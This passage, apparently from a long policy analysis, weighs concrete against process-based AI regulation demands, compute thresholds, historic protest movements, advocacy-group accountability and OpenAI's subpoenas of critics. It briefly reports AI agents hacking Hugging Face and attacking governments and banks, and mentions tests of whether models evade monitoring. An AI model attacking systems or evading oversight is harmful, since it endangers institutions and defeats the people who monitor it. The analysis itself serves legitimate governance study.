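| US: ban on superintelligence; pause until a new department sets rules | Both | Sanders and Casar | In committee; expires January 2027 | Introduced 23–24 September 2026 |
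| International treaty to pause frontier AI | Both | PauseAI, MIRI | No treaty | Demanded since 2023 |
| UK: binding citizens' assemblies | Process-based | Pull the Plug | Not adopted | Demanded since 2026 |

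## Do concrete demands work better than process-based goals?

Concrete demands on AI have so far shown no clear advantage over process-based goals in becoming law. Bans and pauses have failed, while modest duties have often passed. But there are few cases, and a demand also has to attract supporters and survive negotiation. Older movements offer more evidence on how demands do in those two respects.

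### What concrete demands are good for

People will march for a pause in AI development, but they seem much less likely to march for an accreditation scheme for auditors, even if the scheme would do more good.

A specific demand also lets supporters tell whether they have lost. ControlAI's British signatories can point out that the government promised binding regulation in 2024 and hasn't introduced it. But if ministers produced a weak bill, the signatories would have no agreed text to compare it with.

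The third advantage is that a specific demand is harder to satisfy with a gesture. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build stronger ones. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders can't check any of this. They never saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin and which research counts as safety work exempt from the wait. The writer accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, since a false statement in its share prospectus would be a legal risk. Still, these measures would satisfy a demand to "slow down" but not a demand for no training above a stated limit, with inspectors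 to check.

### What procedures are good for

Legislators who regulate AI early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to AI's risks. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" and presents California's SB 53 as a partial answer, because the law requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and officials can use what they learn to write better rules later.

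Fixed rules can miss incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state didn't think the break-in met SB 53's threshold for reporting. Legislators writing in 2025 hadn't imagined anything like it. A regulator with a general power to demand information could have asked OpenAI about it anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar advantage. It was set up in 2023, and three years later it sent Andy Burnham a warning that nobody could have drafted when it was founded.

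Process-based goals also let people work together when they disagree about what the rules should be. PauseAI and the AI developer Z.ai could both sign the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* because it left the choice of red lines to negotiators.

Finally, a procedure can make the result more legitimate. Critics say a handful of rich donors are behind the demands for AI regulation. It would be difficult to say that about rules written by a hundred people picked by lot.

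### Can a movement change its mind?

Leicht thinks the loyalty a concrete demand inspires is a problem. Members judge their movement by whether it sticks to its demand, so changing the demand can feel like betrayal and start a split. But the right AI policy keeps changing, depending on how good Chinese models are, how much computing power goes into running models rather than training them, and how much ability models gain in the later stages of training. Leicht cites a pause at GPT-4's level and a training threshold of about 10^25 operations as demands that had become unworkable by 2025.

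He also thinks that the easier demands AI safety groups had been focusing on, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, are too small to rally a movement. If he is right on both points, advocates have to choose between demands that draw large protests but become outdated and demands that can be enacted but don't mobilize people.

His comparison is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different reasons behind one policy, but in his view nobody could move them on to another issue, and he cites the collapse of the UK Independence Party (UKIP) after the referendum as evidence. This is a poor example because UKIP's former leader, Nigel Farage, took many of the same voters to the Brexit Party, which came first in Britain's 2019 European election, and later to Reform UK, which campaigned mainly on immigration. A movement can change its demand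 if it has a leader its supporters will follow, but that does little to ease concerns about co-option.

Da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", and that organisations such as MIRI can work out the details and revise them. PauseAI has revised its own demand, replacing the numerical limits of 2024 with a halt to "frontier" development, and no split over the change became public.

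But PauseAI avoided the problem by making its demand less concrete. Leicht is therefore right that a mass movement shouldn't campaign for a number, though it may still be able to campaign for a pause if somebody else keeps the number up to date.

### Two thresholds, worked through

A numerical threshold can go out of date. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill use 10^25. Companies mostly keep their training figures secret, so for a long time outsiders could only guess which models fell between the two.

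Anthropic's chief science officer gave them some support on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic added that many of these models had used "considerably less", and that the figures included the later stages of training.

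Anthropic didn't say which models were on which side. Vladimir Nesov tried to work it out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Fable is Anthropic's larger line of public models, and Opus is a smaller one.

| Model | Nesov's guess at training operations | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.0 | About 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
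| Claude Opus 5.5 | Probably more than 10^26 | Probably | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | Possibly less than 10^26 | Unclear | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Probably less than 10^26, perhaps 7.5 × 10^25 | Probably not | Probably |

The last figure is a quarter of Nesov's earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26, a reduction he considered after reading Anthropic's disclosure. These figures are all one commenter's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 covers only the largest Claude models and perhaps the newest Opus, while a threshold of 10^25 covers every model in the table. Under SB 53, Anthropic would not have to publish a report on the models below the 10^26 threshold, although some of them were among the best in the world.

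The gap will widen as training methods improve. Nesov estimates that the improvements of 2026 let a developer get the same result with about a third of the computing power. Fable 5.0 took perhaps 3 × 10^26 operations, so an equally capable model would now take about 10^26, right at the higher threshold. Three more improvements of the same size would reduce that to 3.3 × 10^25, then 1.1 × 10^25, then 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Setting the threshold at 10^25 instead of 10^26 therefore keeps equally capable models covered for about two more rounds of improvement (3 × 3 = 9, or nearly 10). If a round takes a year, that is about two years.

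The lower threshold has drawbacks too, because it covers many more models, including some that nobody fears. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, addresses this with a test of company size. Its rules would apply above 10^25 operations, but only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. This would exempt universities and startups, but also a small company that had found a very efficient way to train a dangerous model.

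Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect his company more than most because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He concedes, however, that Anthropic doesn't know how much computing power other developers use. He also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, but SB 53's narrow list of reportable incidents could explain that equally well.

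The disclosure is worse news for a pause treaty. backslashN worried that inspectors who watch only large chip clusters would miss dangerous projects, and another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than the designers of one pause plan had assumed. Nesov answered that the risk depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need, and that a model at Fable 5.0's level needs about 10^26 operations even with the new methods. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 operations leaves much more room for error.

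One alternative to counting operations is to measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab set limits based partly on this loss and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of the evidence for this objection. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3.

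Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, measure how much AI research is being done by AI, and have independent evaluators inside the labs. Anthropic has its own reasons to prefer some measures to others, but two companies that both say they want limits couldn't agree within two weeks on what to limit. That is a good argument for giving somebody the job of choosing and revising the measure.

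The EU already combines a numerical threshold with a procedure that lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, a state agency recommends new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

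### Fifty-three protest groups

Researchers have studied what successful movements ask for, though none of the best-known studies sorts demands into concrete and process-based ones.

Sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) examines a random sample of 53 American groups that challenged the powerful between 1800 and 1945. Gamson recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice and whether its members won "new advantages", meaning some of what they wanted. Twenty groups got both, 22 got neither, six won only advantages, and five won only acceptance.

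The largest difference was between groups that aimed to displace an opponent and groups that did not. Only one of the 16 that did won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. Groups with a single issue also did better than groups with several.

Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalysed the same data, considering many factors at once, and again found that the most important was whether a group wanted to displace its opponent. Alliances and the absence of internal splits came next, followed by "specific and limited goals". This finding comes closer than any other in these studies to supporting concrete demands, but it doesn't separate the effect of specific goals from that of limited ones.

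Jack Goldstone disagreed more fundamentally in 1980, arguing that a group's organisation and tactics made almost no difference. In his analysis, groups that didn't try to displace anyone usually won eventually, and tended to win during national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson rejected this. In 1992 Frey, Dietz and Kalof used newer statistical methods and found that whether a group tried to displace anyone and whether it split internally mattered most, which partly supported Gamson.

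The sample has only 53 groups, so recoding a few cases or adding a few variables can change the results, and the finer points aren't reliable. But the finding that displacement goals hurt a group's chances of success held up in every reanalysis. That should worry groups that want a permanent ban. Stop AI, for example, wants to put the frontier companies out of business, which is displacement. A pause would let the companies survive but forbid the work their investors are funding, so they will probably fight it almost as hard.

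For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues interviewed more than 300 people and spent four years following 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. Policy didn't change at all on about 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot. The side defending the existing policy had a large advantage. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

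This fits the AI record well. Safety groups won their most lopsided victory, the 99–1 Senate vote, while defending states' existing power to pass AI laws. Despite its money, the industry has failed to win federal preemption ever since. The study is also a reason not to assume that small demands are safer. If most proposals fail and the successful ones tend to be large, a group that always asks for a little may wait just as long and get less.

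### The nuclear freeze

The campaign most like PauseAI's is the American nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was short enough to print on a ballot, and in 1982 voters approved it in most of the states that held a referendum. That June about a million people marched to Central Park in New York.

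In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. But the resolution couldn't bind the president, and its opponents had added a condition that would end the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow soon enough. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn.

Politicians can respond even to a concrete demand with a symbolic gesture. Congress could endorse a nuclear freeze but couldn't negotiate one, so members could vote for it with little political risk and then vote for the MX missile. Any parliament that passes a motion in favour of a treaty could treat PauseAI's supporters the same way.

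The movement may still have changed policy. Ronald Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in 1984 and signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the marchers and how much to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil, which began blocking British roads and oil terminals in 2022, made a demand that was easier to meet. It asked the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. One government could do this alone, and anyone could see whether it had.

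Labour pledged in opposition to issue no new oil and gas licences and kept the policy after winning the 2024 election. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that its demand had become government policy and that it would stop its protests. Nobody can show that the protests caused the change, since Labour had its own plans for clean energy and most of the public disliked Just Stop Oil. The policy also left existing licences in place.

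By the summer of 2024, when Just Stop Oil was close to winning its original demand, it had moved on to a much larger one, a treaty to end the use of fossil fuels by 2030. It made no progress on that and closed within a year. Leicht could cite this as an example of a movement failing to move its supporters on to a new demand. But advocates of concrete demands can say that the group did what it set out to do and then stopped, which few movements manage.

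### Citizens' assemblies in Britain and France

Extinction Rebellion, whose co-founder Frieda Lurken later helped start Pull the Plug, launched in 2018 with three demands. One was a process-based goal, a citizens' assembly on the climate whose decisions the government would follow. Another was for Britain to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025.

Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK the following year. It brought together 108 people, chosen to reflect the population, over six weekends in 2020. The committees asked them how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, but Parliament had already settled the date, which was the most contentious question. The assembly's recommendations were only advice. Members strongly backed a tax that would rise the more often people flew, and the government didn't introduce one.

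After France's yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to find fair ways to cut emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or to Parliament, or to enact them directly through regulations. Macron immediately rejected three of their 149 proposals, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and ministers and legislators weakened many of the others. For example, the citizens wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

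The process worked better in Ireland. A citizens' assembly recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and voters removed the constitutional ban the following year. Only a referendum could change the constitution, so the assembly's work led to a binding public vote. Politicians had a strong reason to hold one because many of them wanted somebody else to settle the question.

Transformer notes that demands for citizens' assemblies have rarely made much headway and expects demands for AI assemblies to struggle too. Pull the Plug seems to have learnt from France, since it asks for assemblies whose decisions bind the government. But Macron had also made a promise to France's assembly, so a better safeguard would be a law, passed before the assembly meets, that fixes its question and requires Parliament to vote on its proposals as written.

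### Killer robots

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, began in 2013. Its demand for a binding treaty is fairly concrete, and most governments now support it. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. In November seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Russian objections defeated the plan after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The members instead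 agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states were content to talk for a fourteenth year. Both have a point, but two more years of talks under the same rule would leave Russia with its veto.

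Campaigners against landmines faced the same obstacle in 1996, when that convention failed to ban mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside it, and 122 of them signed one in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty still greatly reduced the use and trade of mines. Opponents of autonomous weapons could take the same route. Advocates of an AI pause would gain much less from it, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out almost every frontier developer.

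### Reading the AI record

There were sixteen main legal demands on AI between March 2023 and December 2026, from the six-month pause to Pull the Plug's assemblies. They can be sorted by type, or by whether they would directly stop a company from doing something it wants to do, such as training or releasing a model.

| Kind of demand | Made | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 8 | 3 |
| Process-based | 3 | 1 |
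| Both | 4 | 1 |
| Unspecified | 1 | 0 |
| *Would directly stop a company* | 8 | 0 |
| *Would not* | 8 | 5 |

Whether a demand is concrete or process-based makes hardly any difference to its success, while its ambition seems to make all the difference. The sample is tiny, though, and the counts depend on which demands are included. In September 2026 Gavin Newsom signed two process-based laws, which set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). With these additions, and with California's two laws counted as one demand, four of nine concrete demands and two of four process-based ones have succeeded.

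Sorting the demands by ambition also takes judgement. The EU's regulator can restrict the sale of a model, so it could count as a demand that would stop a company. The score would then be one out of nine against four out of seven, still a large gap.

New York's law largely copied California's, so the two are closer to one success than two. Groups also choose demands they expect to win. SB 53's sponsors, for example, could tell from the advice of Newsom's experts what he was likely to sign. If groups ask for easy things when they want a law and hard things when they want attention, easy demands will pass more often. But a group that switched from hard demands to easy ones might not make AI any safer.

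The table also doesn't show whether the failed demands helped the successful ones. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look reasonable, and Alex Sobel's kill switch proposal may have done the same for the British government's clause on inspecting AI companies. A handful of cases is too few to tell whether the weaker measure would have passed without the stronger one.

Events may matter more than wording, as Goldstone argued about the older protest groups. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. In November 2026, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies, he published recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The demand had hardly changed in two years, but he now had strong reasons to accept it, including a likely run for president.

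### Whoever runs the procedure

A weakness of process-based goals in almost every case is that whoever controls the procedure largely controls the result. The Commons committees wrote the question for Climate Assembly UK, Macron decided what became of the French proposals, and Russia could use the consensus rule in Geneva to block agreement. A group that wins a procedure but no say in who runs it still has to win the same argument, possibly in a setting where its opponents are stronger.

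In California, the debate is now about who chooses the auditors. Amendments meant to address opponents' concerns removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis. The state is now creating a register of auditors, but AI companies could still choose and pay them. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing group METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even without a bribe, an auditor who fears losing a client may give the company the benefit of the doubt.

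Companies have noticed that details matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in 2026, which spelled out the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the ways of measuring models or the bodies that would assess them. If Congress passed it in that form, the states would lose their laws at once, while the protections meant to replace them would depend on rules and institutions that did not yet exist.

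Somebody still has to interpret concrete rules. Officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold, and companies count their own training operations. But a number or a deadline leaves less room for interpretation than a mandate to "assess" or "elaborate". It also gives outsiders something to cite when an official ignores a violation.

Advocates can make a procedure harder to capture by settling in advance who sets the question, who appoints the decision-makers, and what happens if they can't agree. The deadlock rule matters a great deal for a pause, because a deadlock would prolong the pause under the Sanders–Casar bill but let training go ahead under Dario Amodei's plan.

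Newsom's experts have proposed that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will sign or veto whatever they pass.

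## To whom do the groups answer?

Advocacy groups now write bills and brief prime ministers though nobody elected them, so somebody needs to check on them. They can answer to their boards and funders, to their members, to the law and the public, and to their own stated aims.

| Answerable to | What can happen to a group that does badly | Where outsiders can look | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and funders | The board dismisses the director, or donors stop paying | Company registers, grant lists | Founders may control the board |
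| Members | They leave and take their work with them | Charters, codes of conduct | Few groups have members, and fewer let them vote |
| The law and the public | Fines, court orders, bad publicity | Tax forms, accounts, lobbying registers | Most records omit donors' names |
| Its own stated aims | Embarrassment | Impact reports, evaluations | The group chooses what to measure |

### Boards, funders and members

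Funders have the most immediate power. The Center for AI Policy closed after its usual donors declined to fund it. But donors can't withdraw money they have already given. The Future of Life Institute is funded largely by Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift, so only its board could stop its leaders from making a bad decision.

A board is a weak check if the founders control it. The newsletter writer sayerji (2026), a hostile critic of ControlAI, looked the group up in Britain's company register. ControlAI is legally Secure Future Research Ltd, a private company with no shareholders or charity status. Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens each hold more than a quarter of the votes and can appoint or remove directors. Together they have a majority, so nobody else in the company could dismiss Miotti over a failed campaign. This is normal for a young organisation, but it means only the funders could force ControlAI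 to change course.

Members also have little formal power. ControlAI has no voting members, and PauseAI's charter commits its chapters to the pause without giving them a vote on it.

### What the public record contains

American non-profits send a Form 990 to the tax authorities every year, and anyone can read it. It lists a group's income, its spending and what it pays its leaders, but the public version leaves out most donors' names. It also comes late, since a group that uses the calendar year doesn't have to file for 2026 until May 2027 and can extend the deadline to November.

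Britain requires less from a company like ControlAI. ControlAI's published accounts don't show its income, spending or funders, according to sayerji, and its website doesn't either. If it became a charity, it would have to publish more and answer to a regulator, but it couldn't campaign as freely.

Lobbying registers have similar gaps. In the United States, groups that employ lobbyists report every three months which bills they worked on and roughly how much they spent. Britain's register covers only firms that lobby ministers or the most senior officials for clients, so a group whose own staff brief backbenchers doesn't appear in it. Ministers publish their meetings, so lgonza and a co-author could count 530 with industry and its supporters. MPs don't have to publish theirs, so almost everything outsiders know about ControlAI's 160 meetings comes from ControlAI.

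### How well do groups measure themselves?

ControlAI measures itself more thoroughly than most groups. It publishes an annual impact report and shares figures with outsiders. In the United States, for example, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, a rate of about a hundred offices per full-time employee per year.

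These are outputs, which a group can count as it goes along. An outcome is a change in what a government or company does. ControlAI's outputs in Britain have been excellent, but the government has refused both the kill switch and the ban. Even friendly evaluators can blur the two. lgonza and a co-author compared the signatures ControlAI gathered in its first 16 months with the first 18 months of the Big Ask, a period that ended with a climate bill in the government's programme. ControlAI's campaign was 18 months old in June 2026 and had no government bill.

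Other groups have the same problem. Public First can point to ten winning candidates but no federal law, and PauseAI UK can point to marchers but no treaty. These outputs may still lead to results later, but a group that reports only outputs will seem to be succeeding as long as it stays active.

The best example of an organisation admitting failure concerns research. In December 2020 MIRI's leaders told supporters that the research programme they had started in 2017 had largely failed, and that they no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI later turned to arguing for an international halt. Advocates have been open about other kinds of problems. PauseAI has explained why its old leadership team didn't work and has warned when its money was running out. Such problems are easier to admit than a failing theory of change, because they give supporters a reason to donate.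 PauseAI's move away from numerical limits and ControlAI's move from regulation to a ban look like responses to events and arguments, not to a measured failure.

Few groups set targets that they could clearly be seen to miss. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* did, with a deadline of the end of 2026, and by early December governments had agreed to nothing like what it called for. In January its organisers can say that they missed their target, or they can point to one of the smaller diplomatic steps they said might be possible. PauseAI UK could create a similar test by publishing an attendance forecast before each march and a count afterwards, since it already estimates how fast attendance grows. Animal welfare groups went further and tracked how many companies had kept their cage-free promises, as well as how many had made them.

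### The OpenAI subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to use the courts to find out who was behind its critics. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the company, was suing to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. Several non-profits also opposed the change, and OpenAI suspected that Musk was paying them. In August its lawyers began sending them subpoenas, which can legally require people outside a case to hand over documents.

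At least seven non-profits received them, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*:

- Encode
- The Midas Project
- the Future of Life Institute
- the San Francisco Foundation
- Ekō
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI)

Some of their leaders received personal subpoenas too. A sheriff's deputy came to serve Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. A man came to serve Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, at his home in Oklahoma on 19 August, but Johnston was away.

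*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's nine requests to Encode. Several were about Musk, including any part he had played in founding Encode and any money he had given it. OpenAI also wanted the name of every donor to Encode, with amounts and dates, all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's structure, and everything Encode had about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Johnston said OpenAI was in effect asking him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

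OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a routine part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, told reporters that the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

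OpenAI had reason to ask Encode about Musk, since Encode had taken a side in his case. It also had reason to ask the Future of Life Institute, because Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, before OpenAI existed. OpenAI had much weaker grounds for suspecting other groups. It suspected a link between Musk and CANI because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners said they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

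Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking Musk's money, and nobody has produced evidence that they did. Calvin said Encode had never spoken to Musk. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's funding with "man I wish", and pointed out that the Midas Project's public tax form showed income of less than $75,000.

Calvin thinks OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), he connects the subpoena to OpenAI's attempt to change SB 53. The company had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Kwon replied that OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill, and that lawyers normally begin by requesting "all" documents and then negotiate. That answer is less convincing because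 OpenAI reportedly also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other bills, and neither request had much to do with Musk's money. One bill was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and the other might have blocked the company's restructuring.

The subpoenas mostly failed to get information. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Encode objected to its subpoena, handed over nothing and heard no more. By October Kwon said that the time for such requests had passed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. A judge dismissed Musk's case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026).

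The dispute still caused the groups problems. Encode, which had three full-time staff, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, at least one of them because of the dispute. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

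The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his whole career by doing so. The subpoenas didn't silence the groups. SB 53 became law, and Johnston later investigated the industry's campaigns. But nobody can know how many employees or donors avoided these groups after seeing what OpenAI had asked for.

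### How much should donors have to reveal?

American law has long protected the privacy of people who support unpopular causes. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because members might face reprisals. In 2021 the Court struck down a Californian rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. Both cases involved state governments, but donors can fear companies too. An engineer at an AI lab who gives $200 to the Midas Project has good reason to keep that from the lab.

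The public also has an interest in knowing who pays for political campaigns, because a donor who supplies half a group's budget can influence its demands, and a donor with shares in an AI company may gain or lose from a law the group wrote. These concerns don't apply to someone who gives $200.

Non-profits on the European Union's lobbying register must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the group's budget. If AI groups everywhere did this and also named large donors with a stake in an AI company, readers could judge the conflicts of interest while ordinary supporters stayed anonymous. Confidential sources would also be protected, since they aren't donors.

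Such a rule would be awkward for Pull the Plug, whose anonymous backer works in the AI industry and might lose their job if named. But the group could at least publish how much of its budget comes from this donor and whether the donor owns shares in an AI company.

### Who wrote the ban bills?

Disclosure became an issue again in September 2026, when legislators in London and Washington proposed bans on superintelligence within a few days of each other. sayerji wrote that the Sanders bill had been "drafted in London" by ControlAI, but corrected this in November. ControlAI wrote the British bill and was only consulted on the American one, as Perrigo had reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (TIME, 2026). Wired described ControlAI's contribution to the American bill as "input" from its US division, which Connor Leahy heads.

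The day before Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, ControlAI published the text and said the group had drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel then told the Commons, "I also would like to thank ControlAI for its support with the Bill."

"Support" is a vague word for writing the whole text, and it seems to be customary. Lord Fairfax used it in January when he thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare a speech on superintelligence, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. He called ControlAI "a company working in this area", which is legally correct but could have made listeners think it was an AI business. Parliament's page for Sobel's bill doesn't name the drafter, and sayerji found that Sobel's press materials didn't either. Those are fair complaints, but news reports had identified who wrote the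 bill before Parliament saw it.

The sponsors of the American bill were less open. Sanders's press release of 3 September named no outside drafter, according to sayerji, and neither does the later announcement that Orlando Advocate reprinted. The public learned of ControlAI's role from TIME and Wired, on 8 and 9 September. The Associated Press did get a statement naming AI company employees who endorsed the bill. Nobody has explained ControlAI's input, which could have been anything from a phone call to several clauses. California's formal sponsor system handles this better, since anyone could see that Encode was one of the groups behind SB 53.

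Sayerji's more serious charge is about money. Jaan Tallinn, the only funder of ControlAI whom journalists have named, led Anthropic's first major funding round. Sayerji argues that the American bill would favour companies such as Anthropic, which don't let people download their models. The argument has some merit, because the sponsors' summary, quoted by MeriTalk, says the ban covers any system that people could "easily" modify to reach the prohibited abilities, and downloaded models are much easier to modify. But the bill would also stop Anthropic from training its next advanced model, and Tallinn has been open about wanting a prohibition, having signed the 2025 superintelligence statement under his own name.

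ControlAI could have made this a much smaller story by listing its funders on its website. Tallinn's support for the cause was already public, so the omission mainly helped ControlAI's critics.

### Do the industry's groups disclose more?

Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, was far less open than ControlAI.

| Activity | Who was responsible | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
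| British ban bill | ControlAI wrote it | ControlAI published it the day before |
| American ban bill | ControlAI advised the sponsors | TIME and Wired reported it |
| Paid videos about the threat from Chinese AI | Build American AI, through a marketing agency | The agency offered the work to a journalist, Taylor Lorenz |
| AI-generated "journalists" who attacked the industry's critics | A contractor that Build American AI paid | Tyler Johnston exposed it |
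| Two X accounts, one mocking "doomers" and one posing as a violent one | Lorenz and Johnston connected them to Build American AI | Lorenz and Johnston published the connection |

According to Obsolete, Leading the Future said that an outside supplier had used the fake journalists without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement. That may be true, but it ended the arrangement only after someone outside the group had exposed it.

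The influencer payments exploited a gap in American rules, which generally require influencers to tell viewers when a company pays them to praise a product but don't cover political opinions. AI safety groups should have to disclose such payments too. lgonza and the co-author say ControlAI builds public support partly by working with content creators. If ControlAI pays any of them, viewers should know.

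The industry's groups also conceal some of their donors. Build American AI doesn't have to report its donors, but Leading the Future's super PAC does, which is why the public knows about Greg Brockman's $25 million. The donors to Innovation Council Action, another pro-industry group, are unknown. OpenAI says that it has never funded Leading the Future or Build American AI, and that Brockman gave his own money. Yet in June 2026 Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has said he isn't involved in running Leading the Future day to day, though he reportedly "helped set up" the network.

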